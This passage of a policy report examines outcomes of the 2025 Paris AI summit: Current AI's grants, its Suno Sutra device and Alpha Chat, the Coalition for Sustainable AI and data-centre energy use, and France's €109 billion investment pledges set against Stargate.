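Bdeir is an engineer who founded littleBits, a maker of educational electronics, and later ran AI strategy at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. In *Public Interest AI*, she calls open hardware for AI "as critical as open data", and in June 2025 she published "AI Hardware Must Be Open" in MIT Technology Review. In keeping with this view, Current AI's first product under her was a device.

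Her appointment seems to have changed the organisation. Tisné described to Kahn a foundation that would mostly make grants and focus on new public datasets. In Delhi, Bdeir said Current AI wanted to learn what a partner cared about, build something with that partner, and release the result as a public good. Current AI now both makes grants and builds with partners. These take different skills, because a foundation has to choose good projects, while a builder also has to maintain what it makes.

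### Data, openness and accountability

Current AI announced three areas of work at the launch.

Current AI's work on **data** aims to get useful datasets to people who want to build AI for health, education or the media. Tisné thought a lack of data, not of computing power, was holding public-interest AI back, a view also found in the Paris Charter. He told Kahn that governments often have datasets that researchers need, for instance to work on cancer, but that the public cannot easily use them. Governments could also create datasets that companies cannot. In both cases they would have to protect people's privacy, so much of this work is legal and organisational.

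**Openness** covers shared standards and software that anyone can use and adapt. Tisné thought the market "could go either way", towards a few firms with closed models or open models that many people control. Like the charter's endorsers, he favoured small models for particular jobs, which he said developers can more easily check for bias.

**Accountability** covers audits of models and datasets, and ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. This is the area closest to AI safety. Current AI also planned to measure AI's effects on society and the environment.

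Two of these aims can conflict, because openness lets anyone use the data and some communities want to decide who uses theirs. Bdeir told TechCrunch that for some Indigenous languages, developers train models on Bible translations made by missionaries, before the speakers have agreed to anything. In Delhi, Tisné raised the case of communities that regard cultural data as part of their inheritance. Such a community can keep its recordings private, which prevents outsiders from building on them, or publish them under an open licence and give up most of its control. Current AI funds work of both kinds, and Bdeir admits that none of its grantees has fully solved the question of who owns the data.

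### Suno Sutra

Current AI showed its first product, Suno Sutra, on 20 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The handheld device answers spoken questions in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI built it with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology division. Digital India's *Making AI for Everyone*, the government's notice of the event, calls it a prototype. Bdeir said the project had taken about five weeks, although talks with Bhashini had begun before she arrived.

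The main application is for people with impaired vision. The user presses a button, the device takes a photograph, and the user asks a question about it. Digital Watch recorded the explanation by Andrew Tergis, the lead engineer, of what happens next:

1. A speech recognition model turns the spoken question into text.
2. A translation model turns the text into English.
3. A large language model takes the English question and the photograph, and writes an answer.
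4. The translation model turns the answer back into the user's language.
5. A speech model reads it aloud.

In the demonstration, the device correctly named three brands of chocolate bar on a table.

These models normally run on much larger computers. To fit them on the device, Bhashini's engineers quantised them, which means they stored the numbers inside each model less precisely to save memory. This usually makes a model somewhat less accurate. Shalindra Pal Singh of Bhashini said his team had avoided any loss of accuracy, but he gave no figures.

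Another weakness of a five-step chain is that mistakes pass from one step to the next. If each step were right 95 per cent of the time (an invented figure) and the mistakes were independent, the whole chain would be right only about 77 per cent of the time. A misheard word could matter much more to someone asking about the label on a medicine bottle than to someone asking about chocolate.

Translating through English also fits poorly with the project's aims. One speaker in Delhi described a young woman in the state of Jharkhand who was labelling images for an AI system and knew from local experience that a certain insect was good for plants rather than harmful. A translation model can put her question into English, but it cannot give the language model her knowledge. Suno Sutra usefully makes AI available in 22 languages, but its answers still come from an exchange in English.

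Most of the difficult language work predates Current AI. Bhashini started in 2023, sent translators to collect speech and text that did not exist in digital form, and now has about 250 models, which handle 15 million requests a day on 200 graphics processors. Current AI added the hardware, the software that connects the models, and an open design that others can copy. The prototype uses an Nvidia processor, though Tergis said the software did not depend on it.

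Suno Sutra was one of several language tools at the summit. The day before, the Indian start-up Shunya Labs had launched a translation system for 55 Indian languages that anyone can use for free, according to IANS's *India AI Impact Summit*. Sarvam, another Indian company, offers dictation in more than 22 Indian languages that also works on the user's own device.

The partners next launched a competition on 2 June 2026, inviting start-ups, students and researchers to build applications for Suno Sutra or make it smaller and more efficient, according to The Tribune's *Digital India BHASHINI Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch VYOMA*. Twenty teams were to receive developer kits, and the winners could share up to 8 million rupees (a little under $100,000) and might get to work with government departments. Suno Sutra is therefore still a starting point for developers, not a product farmers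 can buy. The competition is a sensible way to find out whether anyone wants to develop it further.

### The first grants

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, 16 months after the launch. It gave $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and tools for auditing AI systems.

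Only about 42 African languages have meaningful support in large language models, according to ICTworks' *$250,000 for African Language AI Projects*. Current AI and the LINGUA Africa scheme are both trying to change this. LINGUA Africa's 26 projects cover more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages. Microsoft, one of the scheme's funders, says more than 500 million people speak them. Without coordination, the two programmes could pay for the same recordings.

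The funding is also small for so many languages. Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation estimated a cost of $1.25 million per language, and at that rate all $3.2 million would cover about two and a half languages. The Kenyan work must therefore build on existing data, collect much less data for each language, or rely on other funders.

The OpenAI Foundation, which is linked to OpenAI, distributed its money differently from Current AI. It received nearly 3,000 applications and gave $40.5 million to 208 American community groups, according to Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits*.

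| Programme | Recipients | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI, first grants | 4 | $3.2 million | $800,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | 208 | $40.5 million | about $195,000 |
| LINGUA Africa | 26 | at most $6.5 million | at most $250,000 |

Current AI's few large grants may suit work such as collecting speech, which needs staff for several years. The small total is harder to explain. The Ford Foundation, a core partner of Current AI, also backs Humanity AI, an alliance of American foundations. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a round more than five times larger than Current AI's total.

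### Alpha Chat, AI Potluck and Sakana AI

In July 2026 Current AI launched a chatbot, Alpha Chat, in Geneva. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, had assembled it in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as a model, safety tools or computing power. All the software is meant to be open source. Bdeir wants to go on to build a complete open "stack", the layers of technology that an AI product needs, from chips to applications.

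The work took only seven weeks because most of the parts already existed. Alpha Chat mainly shows that open parts from different organisations can work together as a product. This matters because a user who wants an alternative to ChatGPT needs a working service rather than separate components.

AI Potluck is probably part of the same effort. Its *AI built and owned by the public* describes a single, easy-to-use AI product made entirely from open-source components, and its *Make AI Yours* introduces version 0.2 of Alpha. The name Alpha, the use of open-source components and the idea of a potluck, where each guest brings a dish, all fit Alpha Chat. But AI Potluck's short self-description does not mention Current AI, and The Next Web's account of Alpha Chat does not mention AI Potluck. Without confirmation of the connection, it would be wrong to count AI Potluck's work as Current AI's.

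Current AI has also agreed with Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that has supported it since the launch, to build a shared open stack for Japanese and for communities in the global South that large developers ignore. Japanese is an odd language to group with those communities' languages, because it has a rich home market and plenty of written text. Sakana's method may be the more useful part. Sakana made its Japanese model, Namazu, by post-training open-weight models, which means taking finished models that anyone can download and training them further on particular material. A group with little money could do the same for a smaller language if it had the data.

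### Small sums and large ones

Current AI's $400 million is about 0.36 per cent of the $112 billion in AI investment that France announced the same week. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the $112 billion is for data centres whose owners expect to make money, but it shows how the summit's promises divided between commercial and public-interest AI.

The $3.2 million in grants is 0.8 per cent of the $400 million. Current AI's total spending is higher, because that figure does not include salaries, Suno Sutra or Alpha Chat. But if the funders were paying in equal instalments over five years, they would have paid more than $110 million by July 2026, and the grants would be less than 3 per cent of that. Either Current AI had a lot of unspent money by then, or much of the $400 million had not arrived.

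When TechCrunch asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir replied, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm." She is right about some of the work. A language with 20,000 speakers needs one good dataset, and its quality would not rise in proportion to the money spent. Brey estimates that the full $400 million would pay for datasets in 320 languages, far more than the 42 African languages that large models now support.

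Her answer is less convincing for the organisation as a whole. In Delhi, five months earlier, she had said Current AI aimed to build public-interest AI at scale, arguing that the dominant companies were so large that an alternative had to be equally ambitious. Current AI's target of $2.5 billion rests on the same idea. Scale matters for a chatbot that anyone in the world can use, even if it may not for an archive of recordings from the Amazon.

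### Can Current AI be a "public option"?

Bdeir wants Current AI to offer a "public option" for AI, free to everyone like the World Wide Web. The phrase comes from American debates about health insurance, where it means a government plan that people can choose instead of a private one. The security expert Bruce Schneier uses it in the same sense. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, he writes that the aim is to counterbalance companies' AI, not replace it, because AI controlled by billionaires and corporations will tend to reflect their interests.

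A public option in insurance works because people can leave a private insurer for it. If the public option is much worse, few people will switch, and private insurers can ignore it. So Current AI would need to offer something good enough for people to switch to, and keep it that good.

Current AI could probably afford to build a decent model once. At the training cost DeepSeek published for its V3 model, which excludes salaries and experiments, $400 million would pay for about 70 training runs. EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that has released several open models, had an annual budget of less than about $3.3 million in early 2025, going by The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Current AI's first grants would have funded EleutherAI for roughly a year.

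The harder problem is that DeepSeek, Mistral and other companies already let anyone download capable models for free, partly to win users from their rivals. They also replace these models often. Current AI would have to spend a large part of its money repeatedly just to match them, and English speakers would gain very little from the result.

Running the service is another expense, and the comparison with the Web is misleading here. The Web is a set of free standards, and whoever puts up a website pays for its server. A chatbot needs computing power for every answer. Nathan Schneider, who has founded a cooperative to run open models for its members, sees this as an opportunity. He writes in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* (2026) that because the cost rises in proportion to use, a small group can start without much capital and let its members pay for what they use. For a free service,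 costs that rise with use are a problem. If each user cost $1 a month (an invented figure), ten million users would cost $120 million a year, and Current AI would spend its $400 million in a little over three years unless governments took over the bill.

Suno Sutra avoids most of this cost because the user's own device does the computing. Someone still has to buy the device, but after that each question costs only electricity. This is probably a better approach for Current AI than a free chatbot, at least in places with poor internet connections.

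A more modest public option, in which Current AI adds what companies leave out of the models they release, is easier to defend. The missing part will not always be language support, since Shunya Labs and Sarvam show that companies will serve Indian languages, which have hundreds of millions of speakers and a government that buys language technology. Companies have much less reason to serve a few thousand people in the Amazon, to ask a community's permission before using its stories, or to pay for independent audits of their own products. The June grants funded this kind of work, and they look like a better use of Current AI's money than Alpha Chat.

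A government insurance plan is public because it is ultimately accountable to voters. Bhashini is accountable to an Indian ministry and handles 15 million requests a day, so it is already closer to a public option than anything Current AI has made. Current AI is accountable to a board whose chair comes from one of its funders, and two of its other core partners, Google and Salesforce, sell AI. Having no shareholders frees Current AI from pressure to make a profit, but it does not give the public a say. The nine partner governments could help by asking for seats on the board, published accounts and a list of who has paid what.

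Relying on companies' open models is also risky, because a company can stop releasing them whenever it no longer gains from doing so. People could keep using the versions they had downloaded, but those would soon fall behind. Good datasets last longer, because developers can use the same recordings to train each new generation of models, whoever builds it.

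## The Coalition for Sustainable AI and the energy question

France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI on 11 February 2025 as a network of companies, researchers and governments. The coalition aims to use AI to protect the environment and to reduce the environmental harm AI causes. Unlike Current AI, it has no money to spend. At the same summit, Macron offered France's nuclear electricity to companies that would build data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

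### How the coalition works

The founding paper of the Coalition for Sustainable AI divides participants into members, which are companies, associations and research institutes, and supporters, which are governments and international organisations. Supporters can lead projects and keep sustainable AI on the agenda of later AI summits and climate conferences. Applicants fill in an online form, and the coalition puts their logos on its website.

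Participants endorse a "shared vision" that calls for standard ways of measuring AI's environmental impact and for studies of a system's whole life, from mining the metals in its chips to disposing of the hardware. It also calls for companies to report their impact and for research into models that need less data and computing power. Participants "encourage" and "advocate" these measures and "understand the need to focus" on them, but they accept no cap on energy use, no efficiency target and no deadline. They also acknowledge that unchecked growth in AI's footprint could undermine the world's climate goals.

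French officials and UN bodies share the secretariat of the Coalition for Sustainable AI. The secretariat mainly maintains the Initiatives Hub, a list of environmental AI projects, and finds conferences where people can present them. Members do not automatically endorse the listed projects. In a 2026 presentation for newcomers, the coalition counted 41 initiatives that use AI for environmental purposes, such as monitoring forests, and 25 that aim to reduce AI's own environmental impact. The same presentation describes the coalition as an informal network with no legal existence or financial commitments, though it appeared at nine major events in 2025.

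Because joining imposes no binding obligations, the coalition could attract participants who would have refused anything stricter. The British government supported the coalition from the start, although it refused to sign the Paris statement.

### Who joined and who stayed out

Counts of the founding partners differ because the list was still growing. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) gives 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, ten countries and five international organisations. The ministry's page names 76 members, ten governments and five organisations, which also total 91.

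UNEP (2025) and IISD (2025), a research institute that reports on sustainable development, both put the coalition's membership at over 100, including eleven countries. A slightly later list in AI Magazine's *Revealed* has 86 members, including new ones such as TotalEnergies, and adding the governments and international organisations brings the total to just over 100. The eleventh country may be Serbia, whose science ministry is on the longer list. All three official and semi-official accounts give 37 technology companies, so probably nobody updated that figure.

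By February 2026 the coalition had more than 220 partners, according to Anne Le Hénanff, a French minister, in Digital Watch's *Smaller Footprint Bigger Impact Building Sustainable AI for the Future*. The coalition's *Members & Supporters* lists 14 governments, which now include India, not one of the first ten, but do not include the United States or China.

The list of AI companies has large gaps.

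| | On the membership list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Nvidia, AMD, Arm | |
| Model developers | Mistral, Cohere, Baidu, IBM, Naver, LG AI Research | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
| Large cloud companies | OVHcloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google |

Google took part in the summit. Its director of sustainability spoke at the launch forum of the Coalition for Sustainable AI, according to the *Forum Sustainable AI Agenda*. But the only Google name on the coalition's membership list is Google Developer Groups Brunswick, a local club.

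These absences matter because Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are among the world's biggest builders of data centres. Many of the companies that joined sell chips, electricity, electrical equipment or data-centre space. They may sincerely want AI to use less energy per task, but most would also earn more if companies built more data centres.

### The energy observatory

The most useful work connected with the coalition comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which has its own staff and budget. Its Energy and AI Observatory, which the Paris statement welcomed, collects data on how much electricity data centres use and how energy companies use AI. The French ministry hoped the observatory would help governments predict demand with a method anyone could examine. The IEA published a report, *Energy and AI*, in April 2025 and an update a year later.

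The latest official estimate, from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), is that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, which would be around 3 per cent of the world's electricity. Not all of this is for AI, since data centres also run websites, email and company databases. But consumption at data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50 per cent in 2025, compared with 17 per cent at all data centres. The world's total electricity demand grew by only 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026).

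The IEA found that in recent years the energy needed for a given AI task had fallen at least tenfold annually. If people replaced every ordinary internet search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now.

Total consumption still rose, because more people used AI and they used it for tasks that need more energy. Generating a video, or having an agent carry out a long series of steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If the energy per step falls to a tenth, but a user switches from short answers to agent jobs that need, say, 500 times as many steps, that user's consumption rises fiftyfold.

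The IEA acknowledges that there are no comprehensive statistics on how often people use AI or what they use it for, and it wants technology companies to disclose their energy consumption more systematically. The observatory can combine data that companies and grid operators report, but it cannot require companies to report. In April 2026 the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, announced a platform where governments and industry would regularly discuss energy and AI.

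### Measuring the footprint of a model

Two honest companies could publish very different energy figures for the same chatbot. One might count only the electricity its chips use while answering a question. The other might add the energy used for cooling and for manufacturing the chips, plus a share of the energy used to train the model. Without a common method, a buyer cannot tell which chatbot is cleaner.

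Before the summit, more than 30 public and private partners drew up a roadmap for such a method with three standards bodies, the ITU, the International Organization for Standardization and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The roadmap lists existing and planned standards, sets out shared principles and shows where the three bodies could cooperate, but it does not measure anything itself. In the partners' update for the Delhi summit in February 2026, ITU (2026) warned that conflicting methods could undermine the whole effort and that good data was still lacking.

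A life-cycle analysis is the most complete kind of measurement. It covers mining the materials, making and transporting the hardware, training and using the model, and disposing of the waste, and it can include water and metals as well as energy. Mistral published one for its large language model in July 2025, which the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Call for expressions of interest for new workstreams* (2025) describes as the first.

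Resilio, a small company in the coalition, is working on a broader analysis of language models, using up to 16 environmental indicators. It plans to finish by the AI summit in Switzerland in 2027. When the coalition prepared its 2026 presentation, only one outside company, the cloud provider Exoscale, had confirmed that it would take part. An ITU working group is also measuring the energy use, water use and emissions of real AI workloads.

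Trade secrets are a large part of the difficulty, because a company that reveals how much energy it took to train a model also gives competitors some idea of the model's size and cost. The coalition's call for new projects included guidelines on how companies could disclose their environmental impact without giving away such information. Researchers would write a first paper, and a group of leading AI companies would then check that its recommendations were practical. The plan is reasonable, but several of the companies whose figures matter most have not joined the coalition.

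### Frugal AI and energy ratings

"Frugal AI" is the French government's term for using AI to do a job with as little energy, data and computing power as possible. A town that wants to sort photographs of potholes, for example, may need only a small image classifier instead of a large general-purpose model. In June 2024, eight months before the summit, France published a General Framework for Frugal AI, a voluntary standard that the government wrote with about 100 companies, associations, researchers and public bodies.

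Energy ratings would let buyers compare how much electricity models use for the same task. A fair rating must also account for quality, because a small model that has to be rerun after a wrong answer may save no electricity. Two competitions linked to the coalition have tested this kind of comparison.

- **The Frugal AI Challenge**, before the Paris summit, attracted more than 60 teams. They built models to detect climate disinformation, fire risk and illegal logging while using as little energy as possible. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, organised it with the volunteer group Data for Good.
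- **The Resilient AI Challenge** came out of the Delhi summit. Contestants compress existing models, as Bhashini's engineers did for Suno Sutra, and the organisers look at both accuracy and energy savings. It has categories for text, audio and images, and the organisers planned to announce the winners in Geneva in July 2026.

A competition rewards a few skilled teams, and a rating affects the market only if customers use it. Governments are large customers, so the coalition's guide to buying sustainable AI, planned for the second half of 2026, could do more than either. Once it is published, a ministry could refuse to buy a system whose energy use the supplier did not disclose. Under the weaker principles from the Delhi summit, countries are only "encouraged to consider" such policies.

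In Paris, India's prime minister said that sustainable AI meant not only using clean energy but also making models efficient in size and in their use of data, according to the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth (2025). A year later Philippe Baptiste, the French minister responsible for research, went further. He said in HEC Paris' *India Summit Asks If AI Can Scale Without Breaking Trust* (2026) that France could not continue with today's models, "with data centers dominating our space", and called the idea "simply not realistic". He wanted to fund research into models that need less energy, while his government was looking for sites for the data centres.

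### "Plug, baby, plug"

On the summit's first day, Bouverot opened the meeting at the Grand Palais by saying that AI could help with climate change but that its "current trajectory" was unsustainable, as Milmo reported in *'Engine of inequality'* (2025). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the summit that AI systems were "already placing an unsustainable strain on our planet", according to the United Nations text of his speech.

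That evening, in the same building, Macron told investors that a friend across the ocean, meaning Trump, liked to say "drill, baby, drill". His own version for France was "plug, baby, plug". Nuclear power stations gave France low-carbon electricity on demand, Macron said, and the country had exported 90 TWh of electricity in 2024. The government had already found 35 sites for data centres. The state-owned power company EDF was offering four more on its own land, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*.

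Macron still thought the exports were a strong argument a year later, and he repeated the 90 TWh figure at a nuclear energy summit (Reuters, *France to harness nuclear power for AI data centre, says Macron*, 2026).

Two of the planned projects are large enough to test his claim. The planned capacity of the campus backed by MGX, the Emirati investment firm, has doubled to 3 gigawatts (GW), according to Bloomberg's *Macron's G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026). The first phase of SoftBank's plans covers 3.1 GW at three sites in northern France. Bloomberg put the power needs of those sites at nearly twice the output of the country's most modern nuclear plant.

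Gigawatts measure power, the rate at which a site draws electricity, while terawatt-hours measure the amount it uses over time. A site that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh.

| Project | Power | Yearly use at full load | Share of 2024 exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX campus | 3 GW | 26.3 TWh | 29% |
| SoftBank, first phase | 3.1 GW | 27.2 TWh | 30% |
| Both | 6.1 GW | 53.4 TWh | 59% |

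On these figures, Macron was right that France produces enough electricity for both projects. But two investors could take well over half of the surplus he was offering to everyone.

### Why full load is an upper bound

A data centre rarely draws all the power its owner requested. Owners install servers over months or years, and the IEA notes that they often request a larger grid connection than they need at first. Servers are also less busy at times, and the load at an AI data centre can swing by more than half its capacity within a second.

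The MGX campus at Fouju, a village south-east of Paris, gives a rough idea of the difference between capacity and consumption. GreenVoice's *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !*, a petition against the original plan from the environmental federation France Nature Environnement, puts the campus at 1,400 megawatts (MW). Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* reports that the regional environment authority estimated the 11 buildings would use about 850 MW. If the larger figure is the capacity and the smaller one the expected consumption, the campus would run at about 61 per cent of capacity. At that rate, the MGX and SoftBank projects together would use some 32 TWh a year, equal to 36 per cent of France's electricity exports.

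Terra Daily compares 850 MW to the consumption of 200,000 French homes, which makes the campus sound smaller than it is. Drawn continuously for a year, 850 MW is about 7.4 TWh, or 37 MWh per home, several times what an ordinary household uses. The comparison works only for the peak power a home might draw.

Some projects will also never be built. Fluidstack, a cloud company, promised at the summit to build a €10 billion supercomputer in France and later abandoned the project.

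However, annual exports overstate what France can spare. Exports of 90 TWh a year average about 10 GW, well above the 6.1 GW that the two projects could draw, but France has the most to spare on mild, windy or sunny days and the least on cold winter evenings, when millions of people turn on electric heaters. A data centre needs power at both times. France will also need more electricity for cars, heating and factories if it is to burn less oil and gas.

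### Grids, water and neighbours

Even when a country has enough electricity, the grid has to deliver it to the site. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts delays of years for transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. Data centres make delivery harder because they cluster together, and the largest ones under construction are 20 times the size of a typical large data centre today (IEA, 2025). A 10 GW surplus across France does not help a data centre whose local substation can supply only a fraction of a gigawatt. The claim "You can plug, it's ready" was therefore an exaggeration for any site without a strong connection already in place.

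Cooling is another local problem. Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and some data centres use large amounts of water to remove it. A national surplus of electricity does not help a town that is short of water. The coalition's shared vision does include water.

The campus planned in Fouju, which has 650 inhabitants, would cost €50 billion. The environment authority called its scale "extraordinary". The plans include 680 cooling systems and 613 backup generators, which the operator would have to test regularly. Jean-François Dupont, who runs the local branch of France Nature Environnement, worries about pollution from the generators, hotter summers near the site, and leaks of "forever chemicals" from the cooling equipment. "We're not against any and all data centres", he said, "but not monsters like this one." About 100 people held a protest picnic in late May 2026.

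Fouju's mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, has good reasons to want the campus. Running costs take up 90 per cent of the village's annual budget of €650,000. The data centre should bring in millions of euros each year, enough to renovate the school and help old people at home. The site is 2.8 kilometres from the village, and Wochenmayer thinks other projects proposed for the land would have brought more traffic. He acknowledged there was no plan to reuse all the heat.

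The project's backers expect it to create 300 to 500 jobs, which is at least €100 million of investment per job. This is normal for data centres, where most of the money goes on chips and buildings, but it makes tax revenue a better argument for the campus than employment.

Opposition has grown since the spring. Celnik (2026), in *Tout le monde déteste les data centers (et l'IA)*, investigated the residents organising against the campus. In October Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l'avenir* (2026), an opinion column hostile to the campaigners, complained that legal challenges were blocking the campus. By November the wider fight over data centres was moving to the courts, as Jiménez Arandia, Saliou and colleagues reported in *Data centers* (2026). Macron had promised investors the speed of Notre-Dame's reconstruction, but that project restored a cathedral people already loved and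 had few local opponents.

### Does low-carbon power make the growth sustainable?

The case for Macron's policy is strongest when a company has already decided to build a data centre and is choosing a country. In the United States, some developers who cannot wait for a grid connection plan to burn gas on site. The IEA estimates that data centres could be running 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. Running the same computers in France would cause much lower emissions.

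French households might benefit too. According to the IEA, new demand can lower electricity prices in a country with a surplus, because more customers share the fixed cost of power stations and grids. It can also raise prices if the grid needs expensive upgrades that everyone has to pay for.

The argument is much weaker if the French data centre is an addition and not a replacement. If a company builds in France but still builds in Texas as well, it hasn't avoided any emissions. Many companies seem to be building wherever they can get power, as spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and is likely to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026.

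People in neighbouring countries use the electricity France exports, and if French data centres take it, those countries will have to generate more themselves. If gas plants replaced all 53 TWh, they would emit about 21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at roughly 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Wind and solar power would replace some of it, so the real figure should be lower. These emissions would not appear in French statistics, so the data centres would still look clean.

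New low-carbon power stations would solve this problem if they opened in time. In 2022 Macron promised that EDF would build up to 14 reactors, but a reactor takes much longer to build than a data centre, and the first phase of the Fouju data centre is due in 2028.

Critics of the coalition object that voluntary reporting does not limit demand, and the evidence supports them. AI's efficiency has improved faster than the coalition could reasonably have hoped, but its electricity use has still risen. Shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections have done more to restrain growth. Because of them, the IEA kept its forecast for 2030 close to the one it made a year earlier, despite a boom in investment. According to the IEA, demand could rise faster after 2030 if suppliers overcome these shortages.

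The coalition's organisers chose Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group that opposes the AI industry's current direction, to give the opening keynote at their forum. She told the audience that she wished more of her allies from labour and economic justice groups were in the room (Myers West, 2025, *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West delivers keynote address*).

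Better reporting would still be useful. A grid operator that does not know how much power a data centre will use may build too little, or build too much and pass the cost on to households. A government also needs reliable figures before it can set a limit or an efficiency standard, but it would have to set these itself because nothing in the coalition's rules leads to them.

Governments can influence demand directly. They can make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they cause. They can also offer what the IEA calls non-firm connections, which let a data centre connect sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is under strain. This would suit France well, since its electricity surplus is smallest on a few cold evenings, when a data centre could postpone some of its training work or run on batteries. France is offering investors land, quick permits and low-carbon electricity,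 so it is in a good position to ask for this flexibility in return.

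## France's €109 billion in investment pledges

Macron announced the €109 billion on 9 February 2025, the day before the summit opened. The AI pledges, made in a single week, were worth more than twice as much as all the projects announced from 2018 to 2024 at Choose France, his yearly meeting to court foreign investors. Companies announced €46.9 billion in projects across all industries at the seven meetings held in that period (France Diplomatie, 2025).

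In his speech at the Grand Palais, Macron described the money as French and foreign private investment that would be "confirmed" at the summit. That wording could include plans that companies had already announced.

### What the pledges were

Gabriel Stargardter of Reuters listed the main pledges during the summit, using statements from the president's office and the companies. The United Arab Emirates was to provide between €30 billion and €50 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance* also reports €3 billion from Iliad, a French telecoms group. The least certain entry in the table is Prologis, an American property company, which the business magazine Managers names among those with projects above €5 billion.

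| Investor | Amount | Purpose | Status in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, through MGX | €30–50 billion | An AI campus of about 1 GW | New, with a very wide range |
| Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm | €20 billion | AI projects up to 2030, including €15 billion for data centres | New plan |
| Fluidstack, a cloud company | €10 billion | First phase of a supercomputer, due in 2026 | New, under a memorandum of understanding |
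| Amazon | €6 billion | Cloud computing up to 2031 | At least €1.2 billion dated from May 2024 |
| Digital Realty, an American data-centre owner | Up to €6 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille | A maximum |
| Prologis | More than €5 billion | No details | Uncertain |
| Apollo, an American investment firm | $5 billion (about €4.8 billion) | Energy for AI | An initial tranche |
| Iliad | €3 billion | AI infrastructure | A plan |
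| Equinix, an American data-centre company | €0.63 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Bordeaux | Part of a €0.75 billion pledge |
| Mistral | No amount given | Europe's largest supercomputer | A plan |

The six best-known pledges, from the Emirates, Brookfield, Fluidstack, Amazon, Digital Realty and Equinix, come to between €73 billion and €93 billion. Prologis, Apollo and Iliad add about €13 billion, which brings the total to roughly €85 billion if the Emirates invest the minimum and €105 billion if they invest the maximum.

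The French government therefore probably counted the Emirati money at or near €50 billion. That leaves only about €4 billion, which Mistral and some smaller investors could easily have pledged. If the government had counted it at €30 billion, other investors would have had to pledge the remaining €24 billion.

### How firm the money was

About a third of the €109 billion was weak from the start. The pledges total about €74 billion if the Emirates' contribution is counted as €30 billion and the total excludes Fluidstack's memorandum of understanding and the money Amazon had announced the year before. A memorandum of understanding states what two parties hope to do, but usually doesn't oblige either of them to do it.

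Even that total is generous, because Digital Realty's €6 billion was a maximum and Stargardter's list does not show that Apollo would spend all its money in France. Some companies would probably have expanded anyway. Digital Realty told an inquiry at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that it had worked in France for 26 years and already ran 17 data centres there. Macron may still have helped it to choose France for its next buildings.

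The pledges are "private" in the sense that the money would not come from the French state budget, but the largest one, from MGX, depends on two governments. Bloomberg reported that Macron had personally negotiated it with the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, later became a partner in the MGX campus.

The pledges were about 45 times as large as French public spending on AI under the first two phases of the national AI strategy. The Cour des comptes counted €1.3 billion in the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, and €1.1 billion in the second, from 2023 to 2025.

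### The comparison with Stargate

Macron presented the €109 billion as France's answer to the $500 billion Stargate venture. "It's the same ratio", he said, according to SiliconANGLE. In his speech he said the two were equivalent "if we compare France to the US, as a market".

At the exchange rate of the time, €109 billion was $112 billion. The United States has about five times as many people as France, so a French Stargate of the same size per person would cost $100 billion. The American economy is about nine times as large as France's, so a French Stargate of the same size relative to the economy would cost about $55 billion. Macron's claim holds by both measures, since the pledges exceed the first figure and are about twice the second.

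The timetable weakens the claim. Stargate's backers intended to spend an average of $125 billion a year over four years. Brookfield's pledge runs to 2030 and Amazon's to 2031. If investors spent the whole French sum evenly from 2025 to 2030, they would spend a little under $19 billion a year. That is more than the about $14 billion a year France would need to match Stargate by the size of its economy, but less than the $25 billion it would need to match it by population.

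A bigger problem is that Macron compared a whole country with one project. The French total combines pledges from about ten investors, including ordinary cloud expansion. The American equivalent would include Stargate and everything that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and others are building. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025. Some of that went to projects outside the United States, but even a ninth of it would be $44 billion, more than double France's annual average.

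MGX, an investor in the French campus, also backs Stargate. France was competing with the United States for the same funds and chips.

### What France would need

The Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris think tank, published its own targets in the month of the summit. It wanted France to have at least a tenth of America's AI computing power, in line with the relative size of the two economies. That would take about 5 to 6 GW by 2028.

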